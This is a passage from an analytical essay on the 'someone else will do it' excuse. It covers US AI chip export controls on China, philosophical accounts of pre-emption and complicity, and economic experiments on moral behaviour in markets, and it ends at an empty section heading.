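Huawei's chips are also less powerful than Nvidia's, which makes the shortage worse. According to specifications Huawei published in 2025, its Ascend 950 does about half as many low-precision operations a second as Nvidia's H200, which came out in 2024. Huawei compensates by wiring more chips together. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips, while Nvidia's comparable system has 72. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that CloudMatrix provides nearly twice the computing for about four times the electricity. China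 has plenty of electricity, but a design that uses five times as many chips is poorly suited to a chip shortage.

Some of Huawei's output has also not been an independent substitute for American chips. When TechInsights took apart 910C chips in 2025, it found silicon that TSMC had made in Taiwan, which had reached Huawei through another customer despite American rules. Huawei can draw on that stock only until it runs out.

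Smuggling is a different sort of replacement, since the buyer ends up with Nvidia's own product. On 3 December 2026, Huang told senators that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He had never acknowledged this before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said that Nvidia had not knowingly sold restricted chips to anyone diverting them, and that no company could stop smuggling alone.

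The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, put the number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a central estimate of 140,000. That is a large number compared with Huawei's output in the same period. Smuggling on this scale weakens the controls, but it also weakens Huang's argument, because buyers wouldn't pay smugglers' prices if the second-best product would do.

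### Selling the older chip

In January 2026 the United States moved some way towards Huang's position. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the bureau's presumption against licensing H200-class chips for customers in China and let officials decide case by case. Exporters may send China at most half as many of a given chip as they have shipped to American customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and the Chinese recipient must prevent unauthorised users from accessing them.

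One argument for a compromise like this is that Chinese companies have less reason to invest in Huawei's chips if they can buy a fairly good American one, and they still can't buy the best ones. But the H200 is better than what Huawei could supply in quantity, so selling it gives Chinese developers computing power they wouldn't otherwise have had. The conditions in the rule mostly concern American supply. An exporter must certify that no American customer will have to wait longer, but needn't show that China could have bought anything comparable elsewhere.

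### Renting instead of buying

A Chinese company can also train its models on chips kept in another country. Quartz (2026) reported that Chinese companies may have obtained Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in places like Malaysia. The bureau said in May 2026 that such purchases had needed a licence since 2023.

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 also covers rented computing. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it wanted to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

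Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how this works. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance" (chip speed adjusted for the precision of the calculations), or about 760 H200s. Linked data centres count as one, which makes it harder to split a large customer across several buildings. The rule also applies when a data centre switches to Chinese customers after receiving the chips. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Sales of the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now generally need a licence too, because of the risk of diversion.

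Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This is the best evidence that Chinese developers lack a good substitute for Nvidia's chips. If Moonshot could get as many Huawei chips of similar quality, losing access to Nvidia's would delay it by weeks while it adjusted, rather than by half a year per model.

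If the sources' estimate is right, a company that loses access would need a year to make six months' worth of progress, and would fall another six months behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best public models in early December, so its successors would be about nine months behind a year later. But the estimate assumes a complete loss of access, and the rule allows licences and smaller amounts of computing. The sources may also have had reasons to exaggerate. The rule was barely two weeks old in early December, too new for anybody to have measured its effect on a model.

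Another Chinese company, Z.AI, missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5. One of The Business Times' sources blamed this partly on American companies' defences against copying by distillation, and said the chip rule could now push the release into 2027. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* treats the two measures as combined pressure, so it is hard to say how much of any delay comes from chips.

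The replacement for a chip needn't be another chip. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reports that wider use of distillation could undercut export controls, because developers can copy capabilities from other models that they lack the computing power to build themselves. Better model design can also make up for a shortage of chips. Z.AI says its GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, performs as well as models three or four times the size. A foreign availability assessment would miss both substitutes because it compares chips only with other chips.

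The chips that Chinese companies can no longer rent don't sit idle for long. Data centres in Asia have been approaching American clients to replace Chinese ones, and the cost of renting Nvidia's B300 fell by 7% in November, from $7.72 an hour to $7.19. Other things may have contributed to the fall, but one would expect prices to drop when a large group of buyers has to leave a market. The rule does more to move computing power from Chinese companies to others than to reduce the total, so it is much less useful to someone who wants to slow AI everywhere than to someone who wants to slow China.

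### The first year and the eighth

Most of the disagreement about chips is about how soon rivals could increase their supply. In the seller's elasticity formula, rivals' supply hardly responds at first but responds a great deal once they have built factories. The made-up figures below assume that Chinese companies would buy 100 units of computing power a year if they could, 90 of them American.

| Year of refusal | Chinese chips | Smuggled or rented | Total | Surviving share |
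|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 20 | 35 | 72% |
| 4 | 50 | 10 | 60 | 44% |
| 8 | 95 | 0 | 95 | 6% |

Huang could be right about the bottom row but wrong about the top one. Even in the eighth year, China has no more computing power than it would have had with continued sales. If Huawei grows faster, the refusal stops limiting China's computing power sooner, but it increases that power only if Huawei ends up supplying more than Chinese companies would otherwise have bought from all suppliers.

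The long-run harms to the United States are different. Nvidia loses revenue it could have spent on research. Huawei may start selling to other countries, which is Huang's concern when he says the world's AI should run on American technology. And once China has its own supply of chips, the United States can no longer threaten to cut China off. This last harm is easy to overstate, because a threat has little value if nobody would ever carry it out.

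It is also unclear how much of Huawei's growth the controls caused. China was subsidising its chip industry well before 2022, and Huawei launched its first Ascend training chip in 2019. Controls on chips surely brought Huawei more customers, but controls on chipmaking machines have kept its manufacturers from using the most advanced equipment, which is a large part of why Huawei can't serve those customers. A country that withholds both a product and the tools for making it can considerably delay the arrival of a substitute.

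Whether that is long enough depends on when the computing power matters most. The AI Futures Project expects AI to take over AI research in 2027. If that is right, nearly all the value of a refusal comes in its first two years, and it matters little that Huawei might fill the gap in the 2030s. Huang's long-run argument is much stronger if AI's military and economic importance builds up gradually over decades.

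## Why an act can be wrong even if it changes nothing

By the eighth year of the made-up chip embargo, other suppliers had replaced 94% of what the seller withheld. Suppose they replaced all of it at once, and nobody reacted to the refusal. Then p is 1, H′ equals H and R is zero, so the gain from abstaining is −C. Anyone who judges acts purely by their outcomes must conclude that selling is permissible, and better than refusing if it does any good. Many people can accept this conclusion about chips, but it is much harder to accept about killing someone.

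### The waiting gunman

Suppose Adams shoots Lee dead, but Brown, hiding across the street with a rifle, would have killed Lee a moment later. This is pre-emption, where one act brings about an outcome that another act would otherwise have brought about. If Adams and Brown had fired together, and either bullet would have been enough to kill Lee, the death would have been overdetermined. Venkatesh, in *Utilitarianism and the Social Nature of Persons*, points out that philosophers often confuse the two. "Someone else will do it" is a claim about pre-emption, because the replacement acts only if you don't.

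Adams surely harmed Lee. But on one popular account, an event harms someone overall only if it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it. Lee would have died anyway, so Adams's shot shortened his life by only a moment. If both men had fired together, then on this account neither shot would have harmed Lee, even though the two shots would have killed him.

Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, defends this account by distinguishing overall harm from harm in one respect. Life-saving surgery harms you in one respect, because a surgeon cuts you open, but benefits you overall. In a case Hanna takes from the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman dies of a heart attack just before a flaming cannonball would have killed him. Hanna says the heart attack harmed Batman in one respect because it hurt, and in another because it belonged to a group of events that together deprived him of the rest of his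 life, an idea based on Neil Feit's work on "plural harm". But the heart attack didn't harm him overall unless it hurt more than the cannonball would have. If Batman had known that both were coming, he would have had no reason apart from the pain to care which one killed him.

Critics reply with a case in which Bobby Knight loses his temper with a philosopher called Phil and chokes him. Without his anger management classes, Knight would have dismembered Phil instead, so the simple comparison implies that the choking did Phil good. Hanna avoids this by using a different comparison for free acts. Since Knight was free not to try to hurt Phil at all, Hanna compares Phil's situation with what would have happened if Knight hadn't tried.

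The change doesn't help in Lee's case, because it sets aside only what Adams himself might have done instead, and Brown is still across the street. Hanna accepts this, and treats one person pre-empting another the same way as the heart attack. So even on the improved account, Adams did something harmful to Lee without leaving him noticeably worse off. If Adams still acted wrongly, then an act can be wrong without making anybody worse off overall.

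There is good reason to think Adams acted wrongly. If Brown's readiness to kill Lee made it permissible for Adams to do it, Adams's readiness would make it permissible for Brown too. The more people were ready to kill Lee, the less wrong it would be for any of them to do it. It makes more sense to say that Adams and Brown each owe it to Lee not to shoot, and that Brown can't release Adams from that duty by being ready to break his own.

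### Acts that harm together

In "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit proposed that an act that harms nobody may still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. Lee would have lived if both men had stayed at home, so together they harmed him.

Parfit applied the same idea to what he called the harmless torturers. In Nefsky's version, a thousand torturers each turn up the dial on an electric shock machine by one notch. The victim can't feel the difference between one notch and the next, but by the end he is in excruciating pain. Each torturer can say that the victim would have suffered just as much without him, but Parfit's principle still gives a reason to blame them.

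The principle can condemn innocent people. A neighbour was mowing his lawn when Lee died. If Adams, Brown and the neighbour had all acted differently, Lee would have lived, so the three also form a set that harmed him. To exclude such people, Parfit counted only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. But this can excuse guilty people. Suppose eight people push a car off a cliff onto a house, when six would have been enough. Any three of them could have prevented the crash by standing back, but there are 56 possible trios, and nothing singles out one of them as the group to blame. Nefsky reports that Parfit later admitted that his restrictions excluded the acts he wanted to condemn. Venkatesh notes that they also exclude George, since a weapons programme needs more than one scientist and could end even if George took the job.

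The smallest group can also include somebody who was trying to help. *What We Together Do* (Parfit 1988) discusses a puzzle in which a man is about to cross a desert. One person poisons his water bottle, another punctures it, and he dies of thirst. He would have lived if both had left the bottle alone, so both belong to the group that harmed him. But the person who punctured it may have done so to save him from the poison, hoping that he would reach an oasis in time. Parfit's principle is only that such acts *may* be wrong, so it doesn't imply that this person acted wrongly. But it provides no way to distinguish the would-be rescuer from Adams.

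By 1988 Parfit had given up the principle. He now thought that considering the effects of single acts was enough, provided one asks what people had reason to believe when they acted. Suppose Adams and Brown shoot Lee at the same time. If neither knew about the other, each was attempting murder, and Parfit sees no injustice in punishing each as a successful murderer. If they had agreed to shoot, each made it more likely that the other would, so making the agreement was wrong. If they had no agreement but each expected the other to shoot, each still ought to hold fire if there was the slightest chance that the other would too, because holding fire couldn't hurt Lee and would save him if both did it.

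This covers most real cases, because people are rarely certain what others will do. It works less well when people would suffer for abstaining. A soldier in a firing squad may face prison for refusing, and a tiny chance that the whole squad will refuse may not outweigh that. When there is no chance that the whole squad will refuse, Parfit can criticise only the motives of the people who fire.

Venkatesh applies utilitarianism to groups as well as individuals, and so keeps the idea that a group can act wrongly. On this view, scientists as a group ought to end chemical weapons research, even if George ought to take the job. Venkatesh counts people as a group if they could organise or commit themselves to act together, even if they haven't. Chuck Prince, the chief executive of Citigroup, expanded its business in risky mortgages from 2005, when rivals were profiting from them. If he had refused,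 the bank would have kept losing business or replaced him. On Venkatesh's view, Prince may have had some justification that bankers as a group lacked.

Tiefensee (2019) objects to solutions of this kind in *Why Making No Difference Makes No Moral Difference*, arguing that a group's duty doesn't translate straightforwardly into duties for its members. But the group's duty must at least give them some reason to organise. A chemist who says that refusing alone is useless, but has never asked colleagues whether they would refuse too, has ignored that reason.

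### Beans, notches and drops of water

The torturers have a weaker defence than Adams, because it isn't clear that one notch makes no difference. They are like Glover's bandits, who each took one bean from every bowl. Glover counted each theft as a fraction of a real harm, but he hesitated over contributions that never add up to anything noticeable. He was inclined to say that you did no harm if you were the only person in the country using a heater during a power shortage and knew that nobody would notice the effect.

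One might object that if no single notch makes the pain worse, a thousand notches can't either. Nefsky replies that this reasoning is the ancient paradox of the heap. Removing one hair never seems to make a man bald, yet men do go bald, and philosophers disagree about what to conclude. Two newer arguments avoid the paradox because they don't add up a series of small steps.

In *Against the no-difference argument*, Elga (2023) imagines a discomfort machine with levels from 0 to 1,000. Anyone who defends raising it by one level has to claim that no level is worse than the one below it, and that an act is permissible if it is guaranteed not to make the only person it affects worse off. Elga tests these claims with a case in which the victim will draw one of 1,000 equally likely lottery tickets, and you can choose which lottery they are in.

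| Ticket | Level in lottery A | Level in lottery B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 500 | 499 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 999 | 1,000 |

Whichever ticket comes up, B puts the victim only one level higher than A. If both claims are true, it is permissible to choose B, so B can't be worse for the victim. But each level from 1 to 999 is as likely in A as in B. The only difference is that B replaces a 1 in 1,000 chance of no discomfort with the same chance of horrible discomfort. That is clearly worse, so at least one of the claims is false.

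In *No Free Lunch*, Barnett uses people instead of tickets. Ten thousand thirsty travellers stand on a staircase, one on each step. The canteen on step 1 holds one drop of water, the canteen on step 2 holds two, and so on up to a full pint at the top. The traveller on step 1 proposes that she move to the top and everyone else move down a step. If a single drop never matters, she gains almost a pint and nobody else suffers more. Yet each step still has one traveller and the same amount of water. If the travellers all feel thirst alike, their total suffering can't have changed, so losing one drop must have mattered to somebody.

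Elga's argument is the safer of the two because it concerns one victim, so it assumes nothing about how to compare the suffering of groups. Neither argument identifies the notch or drop that matters, but a torturer who doesn't know which notch it is can't rule out that it is his.

The claim about replacement still holds despite these arguments, as it did in the case of the extra bandit waiting outside the village. Parfit describes people pouring pints of water into a cart for wounded men in the desert. Each pint gives every man a little more to drink until the cart is full, after which another pint only makes a pint spill over the side. A job with a queue of applicants is like the full cart, because whoever takes it only displaces another applicant.

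Nefsky thinks an act can help even if it makes no difference. According to Venkatesh's account of her view, an act can help to bring about an outcome if, when you act, the outcome might still not happen because too few people act that way. Weapons research could end if enough scientists refused to do it, so George could help to end it by refusing. But her view implies that the reason to help is weaker when the chance of the outcome is far from 50%. If nearly every scientist who refuses has a willing replacement, the research is unlikely to end, so George's reason to refuse is very weak.

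Venkatesh adds that George could help make the research less dangerous by taking the job. Or he could aim for the best outcome, in which enough other scientists refuse the job that the research ends, but George still gets his salary. If every scientist aimed for that, the research would continue. This second objection seems a little unfair because it combines two separate goods. Taking the job helps George's family, but it does nothing to end the research. Making the research less dangerous is a real reason to take the job, though, and Nefsky's view doesn't clearly settle whether it outweighs the reason to refuse.

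### Clean hands

Williams also described Jim, a traveller who arrives in a South American town as an army captain is about to have twenty innocent prisoners shot. The captain offers to free nineteen of them if Jim will shoot the other one himself. Williams thought the utilitarian was "probably right" that Jim should do it, though he denied that this was obvious. He made no such concession about George, and wrote that many people would wonder whether taking the job could be the right answer.

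Williams's real complaint was about how utilitarians reach their answers. If Jim refuses, twenty people die because Pedro wants to frighten dissenters. If George refuses, his rival builds weapons for the rival's own reasons. A utilitarian counts these results just as if Jim or George had intended them. That leaves out the special responsibility Williams thought people have for their own acts. On Venkatesh's reading, he thought some commitments are so much a part of a person that the person can't treat them as one more item in the sum, to drop whenever other people's plans change the total. Someone who did would lose their integrity, meaning the unity between their convictions and their actions.

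Glover, who defends consequentialism, calls the refusal to take part in evil the Solzhenitsyn principle. Solzhenitsyn said in his Nobel lecture that the lie may come into the world and even rule it, but not with his help. Glover objects that other people usually suffer when someone keeps their own hands clean. He recalls a story in *The Brothers Karamazov* about a wicked old woman in a lake of fire. An angel is pulling her out with an onion she once gave to a beggar. When other sinners grab hold, she kicks them away, shouting that it is her onion. The onion breaks and she falls back. If Jim says that he simply can't bring himself to shoot, Glover sees a fine trait that is too strong in him. If Jim says he has read an interesting article by Bernard Williams and must keep his integrity even though shooting would save nineteen lives, Glover thinks the story of the onion applies.

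That is a strong objection to Jim's refusing, because nineteen people would die as a result. It is much weaker when refusing changes nothing. If George refuses the job, the only other people who lose out are those who would have shared his salary, so his integrity has to outweigh only C. Ordinary loyalties carry similar weight. Few people would help evict a friend for a small fee, even if another removal firm was sure to do it.

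But integrity gives people a reason to refuse only if they already object to the act. It can explain why George shouldn't take the job, but not why his rival, who has no scruples about it, shouldn't. It also can't explain why Adams shouldn't kill Lee if he is wholeheartedly committed to doing so.

### Taking part

The rival chemist would be complicit too. According to Nefsky, the philosopher Christopher Kutz holds that people take part in a collective action when they intend to do their share of it, and that the whole action is then partly theirs. If you and a friend go for a picnic, and your friend ruins a flower bed with the blanket while you fetch the drinks, you owe the gardener some response too. Either chemist would be joining the laboratory's project on purpose, so either would share responsibility for what it produced. Drivers aren't working together to heat the planet, so Kutz's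 account doesn't cover them as easily.

Nefsky doubts that this makes taking part wrong. You did nothing wrong by fetching the drinks, even if you owe the gardener an apology. Kutz could answer that a torturer, unlike a picnicker, can see the harm coming, but the torturer can also see that his own notch won't change it. Nefsky thinks it is still unclear why sharing authorship of a harm should make his act wrong, rather than only giving him something to answer for.

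Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), treat complicity as a matter of degree. How complicit a person is depends on how bad the main wrong is, how knowingly and freely they contributed, how much the contribution mattered, and how far they shared the wrongdoer's purpose. On this account, a contribution can count even if it made no difference, so long as it could have been needed. Lepora and Goodin think it can be right to be complicit, for example when doctors treat refugees in camps that killers control.

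A consequentialist can explain much of this without treating complicity as a separate wrong. People who join a harmful project often encourage the others, as Adams and Brown would by agreeing to shoot. Where a participant has no such effect, the consequentialist says that his role matters to his own biography but not to the victims. That seems too hasty, because people who have suffered a serious wrong usually care who took part in it. Torture victims, for example, usually still care who tortured them after learning that someone else would have done it instead.

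### Spirals and moral independence

Glover gives reasons for not joining in, but they all concern consequences, so if they hold, abstaining does change something. He thinks people underrate the spiral most. When a small party loses votes, it looks less likely to win, so more of its voters leave at the next election. A falling currency can collapse in the same way. If a few chemists turned down weapons work and it came to look disreputable, others might refuse too.

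It is hard to say where a spiral starts or how fast it will grow. Glover admits that nobody will react differently to a party with 8,341,692 votes than to one with 8,341,691. He would still count one vote as a small share of the total effect, as he did with a single bean. A consequentialist can accept this and reply that the share may be tiny. A refusal that nobody hears about can't start a spiral, so it mattered that security officers stopped Rotblat from explaining why he left Los Alamos.

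Glover also values acts of moral independence, which can weaken social pressure and make people less deferential to the powerful. Solzhenitsyn's defiance in the Soviet Union did far more good than anyone could have calculated. This is a reason to admire and encourage independent people, but Glover warns against inferring that whatever they do is right.

Taking part can also change the person who does it. Glover imagines a chemist who accepts a weapons job in order to slow the work down, doing just enough to avoid being fired. Someone who lies at work every day may find it hard to stay honest elsewhere, and may feel so much self-disgust that the plan fails. A consequentialist has to count these effects, though they could still be less bad than the harm the chemist prevents.

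### Responsibility for what was coming anyway

Adams might admit that he shouldn't have fired but deny responsibility for Lee's death, because Lee would have died anyway. Swenson (2019), in *Luckily, We Are Only Responsible for What We Could Have Avoided*, accepts this limited defense. In one of his examples, John sees a child drowning and is too lazy to help. Unknown to him, sharks would have killed him before he reached the child. John is to blame for not trying, but it seems wrong to hold him responsible for the death.

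Swenson then imagines that Alissa breaks a window with a rock, without knowing that Emily would have broken it otherwise. Alissa couldn't have prevented the window from ending up broken, so he says she isn't responsible for the fact that it is broken. But she could have avoided breaking it herself, so she is responsible for causing the damage and should pay for it. He also distinguishes how many things people are to blame for from how much blame they deserve. Emily's presence reduces the number of things Alissa is to blame for, but Alissa deserves just as much blame as if Emily had stayed at home.

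The opposing view draws on an example by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Black has secretly put a chip in Jones's brain that will make Jones vote for a certain candidate if he shows any sign of voting otherwise. Jones votes for that candidate on his own, so the chip never does anything. Many philosophers conclude that Jones is responsible for his vote although he couldn't have voted differently. Swenson replies that Jones is responsible only for voting that way *on his own*, which he could have avoided.

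This dispute hardly matters to the excuse, because both sides agree that Jones and Alissa deserve full credit or blame. It matters more that neither of them knew about the backup. People who say "someone else will do it" know about the backup, or think they do, and this can change what they are trying to achieve. If Adams knew that Brown was about to fire, he can truthfully say that he didn't expect to shorten Lee's life by more than a moment. Parfit thought that blame should depend on what people intend and try to do, so he would then ask why Adams fired. If Adams wanted to be the one who killed Lee, knowing about Brown doesn't make him less to blame. If Brown had threatened to kill Adams's children unless he fired, Adams deserves much less blame, but mainly because of the threat.

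### What the excuse can justify

The excuse is most plausible for acts that are objectionable only because they add to a total. If buying a barrel of oil is wrong only because it causes the world to burn more oil, and this purchase doesn't, there is little left to object to. The same is true of working as a clerk in an oil company's payroll office, if another clerk would do the job equally well. Complicity might still give the clerk some reason to look for another job, but an ordinary need for a salary could outweigh it.

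For killing, torture and robbery, the excuse can at most reduce blame. The victim has a claim against each person who might do these things, and other people's willingness to do the same doesn't weaken it. The excuse reduces blame only if the agent had good reason to expect a replacement and would have held back otherwise. The firing-squad soldier may meet both conditions, but a torturer who enjoys his work fails the second, even if his colleagues would replace him. Jim's case is different because his act saves nineteen people, and the prisoner he shoots would otherwise have died with them.

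George and the arms dealer are harder to classify, since they supply the means for someone else to do wrong. It helps to ask what each could say to the people the weapons might kill. If George took the job to slow the research down and succeeded, he could tell them that they were safer with him in the post than with his rival. That could justify taking it, though he would have to be honest with himself about whether he was slowing the research. A dealer who sells the same rifles at the same price as another dealer would could tell them only that he had made a profit and left them no worse off. He may deserve less blame than someone who armed the killers when nobody else would, but the potential victims would have no reason to accept his profit as a justification.

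## How people use the argument in experiments

A dealer who says that someone else would make the sale is estimating p, and a high estimate lets him keep his profit. He may be right and acting on that belief, he may sincerely overestimate the chance, or he may hardly care whether the claim is true because it gives him an excuse to offer others or himself. An onlooker can't easily tell which, since the dealer makes the sale and gives the same reason in every case. Experimenters can tell more easily because they can control whether a replacement exists and ask participants what they expect.

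### The price of a mouse

In *Morals and Markets* (2013), the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech gave people in Bonn a choice between €10 and the life of a mouse. The mice were left over from animal research, and laboratories would normally have killed them, so the researchers bought and looked after any that participants saved. *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, by Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, gives the study's best-known result. Of the people who decided alone, 45.9% let the mouse die for €10, compared with 75.9% in a market where buyers and sellers bargained over €20 and each deal killed a mouse.

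Replacement alone does not explain the rise. A trader in a market can expect someone else to make the deal, but Falk and Szech also ran a version with one buyer and one seller, in which either could save the mouse by refusing. Nobody in that version could truthfully say that someone else would do it, yet 26 of 36 sellers (72.2%) still accepted €10 or less.

Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, noticed that the two groups also differed in repetition, since the traders had bargained ten times and the people deciding alone had chosen once. They therefore varied trading and repetition separately, with 404 people in Zurich making the choices. Anyone who took the money cancelled a donation of 60 Swiss francs towards surgery for a leprosy patient in India. The table gives the share willing to do this for 10 francs or less.

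| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Two people bargain | 41.8% | 74.5% |

Repetition made a large difference, but trading made no detectable difference. Part of repetition's effect comes from the measure used, which, as in Falk and Szech, was the lowest price each person accepted in any round. Using each person's median price instead, the figure for ten rounds is about 57% with or without bargaining. The share accepting a low price also stayed fairly steady from round to round. Many people held out in some rounds and gave way in others, perhaps because one generous choice made them feel entitled to a selfish one.

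### When one refusal rarely matters

Psychologists have studied a related effect, diffusion of responsibility, since the 1960s. John Darley and Bibb Latané (1968) had students listen over an intercom to someone who seemed to be having a seizure. Of those who thought nobody else could hear, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. Unlike the dealer, who counts on someone else to do harm, these students were counting on someone else to help.

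Falk, Szech and Thomas Neuber used mice again in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2020). They put people in groups of eight, and eight mice died if at least one member took the money. More people took it than when each decided alone about a single mouse, and people's beliefs about whether their own choice would matter explained much of the increase.

Those beliefs were reasonable. If each of the other seven has a 46% chance of taking the money, the chance that all seven refuse is 0.54⁷, or about 1.3%, so one more refusal saves 8 × 0.013 mice on average, or about a tenth of a mouse. Someone who gives up €10 to refuse pays over €90 per mouse saved. Strictly, this is overdetermination, not replacement. But someone can take the money here and still sincerely care about mice.

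Other people behave as if they had this excuse when they don't. In a game devised by Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang (2007), about a quarter of people deciding alone took slightly more for themselves at a large cost to a stranger. When two people both had to choose the selfish option for it to happen, nearly two-thirds chose it. Either person could still have protected the stranger by refusing, so the excuse didn't apply. Ziegler and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment by Falk and Szech in which almost a third of participants paid to make their own choice less likely to be decisive. Anyone who cared only about the outcome would have had no reason to pay for that, so this is good evidence that some people want an excuse.

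The excuse that someone else will do it anyway seems to have limits. In *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2023), Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir compared selfish acts that another participant could do instead with selfish acts that nobody else could do. Having a possible replacement made people more willing to act selfishly only when no clear social norm condemned the act. This suggests the excuse would tempt someone buying a plane ticket more than someone asked to beat up a prisoner.

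### A market where anyone can fill the gap

Ziegler and colleagues found a case where a norm did not restrain people. They set up markets in Amsterdam, each with five buyers and five sellers, where every trade cancelled a €1.50 donation for measles vaccine. The first trades were worth more than €1.50 to the traders, but later ones were worth much less, and the last gave a buyer and a seller only 20 cents to share.

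In one version, each person could trade only one unit, and in another only three, so in both a refusal reduced the total that the market could trade. In the last version, anyone could trade as many units as the whole market had, so someone else could take whatever one person left. A hundred people took part in each version.

| | One unit each | Three units each | No individual limit |
|---|---|---|---|
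| Share of all possible units traded | 75.5% | 78.3% | 99% |
| People who tried to trade the 20-cent units | 16% | 32% | 83% |

Without individual limits, the last fifth of the trades cost the charity €4.50 and earned the traders 60 cents in total. When the same people decided alone, only 9% would cancel a donation for 20 cents. On average they still rated cancelling one for €1 as somewhat inappropriate, and this rating hardly differed between the markets. They broke a norm they accepted, which is hard to reconcile with Bartling and Özdemir's result. The norm may have been too mild to restrain them, or they may have stopped following it after watching one another trade.

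Of the participants who had put an above-average value on the donations beforehand, 72% still went for the least profitable units, so the results weren't due only to a few ruthless traders. Ziegler and colleagues also ran markets made up only of people with middling views, who knew this about each other, and these participants traded 99.8% of their units. The excuse was true for nearly everyone because nearly everyone acted on it, like the eight chemists who each take the laboratory job because the others will.

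To test whether traders exaggerated how replaceable they were, Ziegler and colleagues asked them how many others would try to trade the next unit, and asked 41 spectators who had nothing to gain from the trades the same question. The traders' guesses were slightly higher, but the difference could be due to chance. With so few spectators, the study could have missed a modest bias. The researchers also paid €1.50 for a correct guess, which gave traders a reason to be accurate that an arms dealer doesn't have.

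In a further test, some traders saw results from an earlier session in which many people had been active, and others saw results from a session in which nobody had. Among traders who moved first, about 70% of those shown the active session tried to trade the next unit, compared with 44% of those shown the inactive one. People who only wanted an excuse would have had little reason to react to this evidence, so at least some traders were acting on what they believed others would do. The 44% could include people who wanted an excuse and people who didn't mind cancelling the donation.

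Learning that others are trading also makes trading look normal, so people in this test may have been copying the others instead of working out that a refusal would be useless. When Ziegler and colleagues asked participants how likely it was that the next trade depended on their own choice, their answers were unrelated to their guesses about how many others were active, though the question may have been too difficult. The jump from 78% to 99% when the limits were removed is stronger evidence for replacement, because that change made refusals replaceable without telling anyone what others had done.

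Their results partly support Falk and Szech in the earlier dispute. Even when each person could trade only one unit, 89% cancelled at least one donation for €1.50 or less over four rounds, compared with 59% of people who made the choice alone four times. Repetition therefore doesn't fully explain why people cancel more donations when trading, though it is unclear why trading mattered in Amsterdam and not in Zurich.

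### Imaginary replacements and real ones

In *Excuse My Behavior*, Danzer and Holzmann (2025) gave people an excuse that, unlike the Amsterdam traders' excuse, was false for the choice they were actually making. They asked about 2,400 Germans to choose between a conventional and an organic cotton shirt, between apples from New Zealand and from Germany, and between a flight and a train from Munich to Paris. For one participant in five, the researchers carried out one of the choices. Participants who picked the cheaper, more polluting option received the price difference in cash. For those who picked the cleaner option, the researchers paid for a matching cut in carbon emissions.

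One group read that if they didn't buy the shirt or take the flight, someone else might. Another read that the shirt might be thrown away or the seat might stay empty. A third read only neutral background, including that other customers could buy the goods. The final estimates are in a chapter of Holzmann's dissertation, *Consumption Choices and Policy Preferences under Social Interdependence* (2026).

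| Polluting option | Chosen with no message | Neutral facts | "Someone else might" | "It might go to waste" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional shirt | 36.3% | +4.6 points | +7.2 points | +12.2 points |
| New Zealand apples | 22.5% | −0.8 points | +1.9 points | +8.2 points |
| Flight | 29.5% | +3.6 points | +6.7 points | +12.4 points |

No other shopper was waiting to take the cash, so the people swayed by "someone else might" were not acting on true replacement. But that message did not work significantly better than the neutral facts, so the result is weak evidence that people want this particular excuse. The message about waste clearly did work better than the neutral facts.

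The waste message also produced the best sign of exaggeration in any of these experiments. It implied that fewer people were flying, since seats were likely to stay empty, yet participants who read it raised their estimates of how many others would choose the flight by about 6 percentage points. Danzer and Holzmann suggest that people who had made the selfish choice needed to think it was common. Overall, participants guessed that 53% would choose the flight, when only 35% did. A week or two later, the researchers told some of them the true figures, and their choices barely changed. The mistaken belief may have been more a justification for their choice than a reason for it, although no money was at stake the second time.

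In another chapter, Holzmann used markets in which some buyers could actually be replaced. Each market had two products. Buying a product paid the buyer €2 and cancelled a 25-kilogram reduction in carbon dioxide emissions. Some of the 1,863 participants were the only buyer in their market, while others shared one with a second buyer, who could buy whatever the first left.

Buyers with their own market bought 0.92 products on average, and first buyers in a shared market bought about as many. Shared markets sold 1.58 products in total, because the second buyers took roughly three-fifths of what the first had left (0.66 of 1.08). So the first buyers were replaceable, but on average they didn't use that as an excuse to buy more. Those who expected to be replaced did buy more. But buying both products would have shut the other person out, and participants thought that less acceptable than buying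 both when alone. A dealer who takes a sale from a competitor is unlikely to have that concern.

Holzmann had participants vote on a carbon price and found that replacement could lower support for it, even though the price would bind the other buyer too. When the money went into the general state budget, 40% of those with their own market supported the price, and support was about 5 percentage points lower among those who shared one. There was no such drop when the money went to climate projects or back to the participants.

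### Who gets the credit

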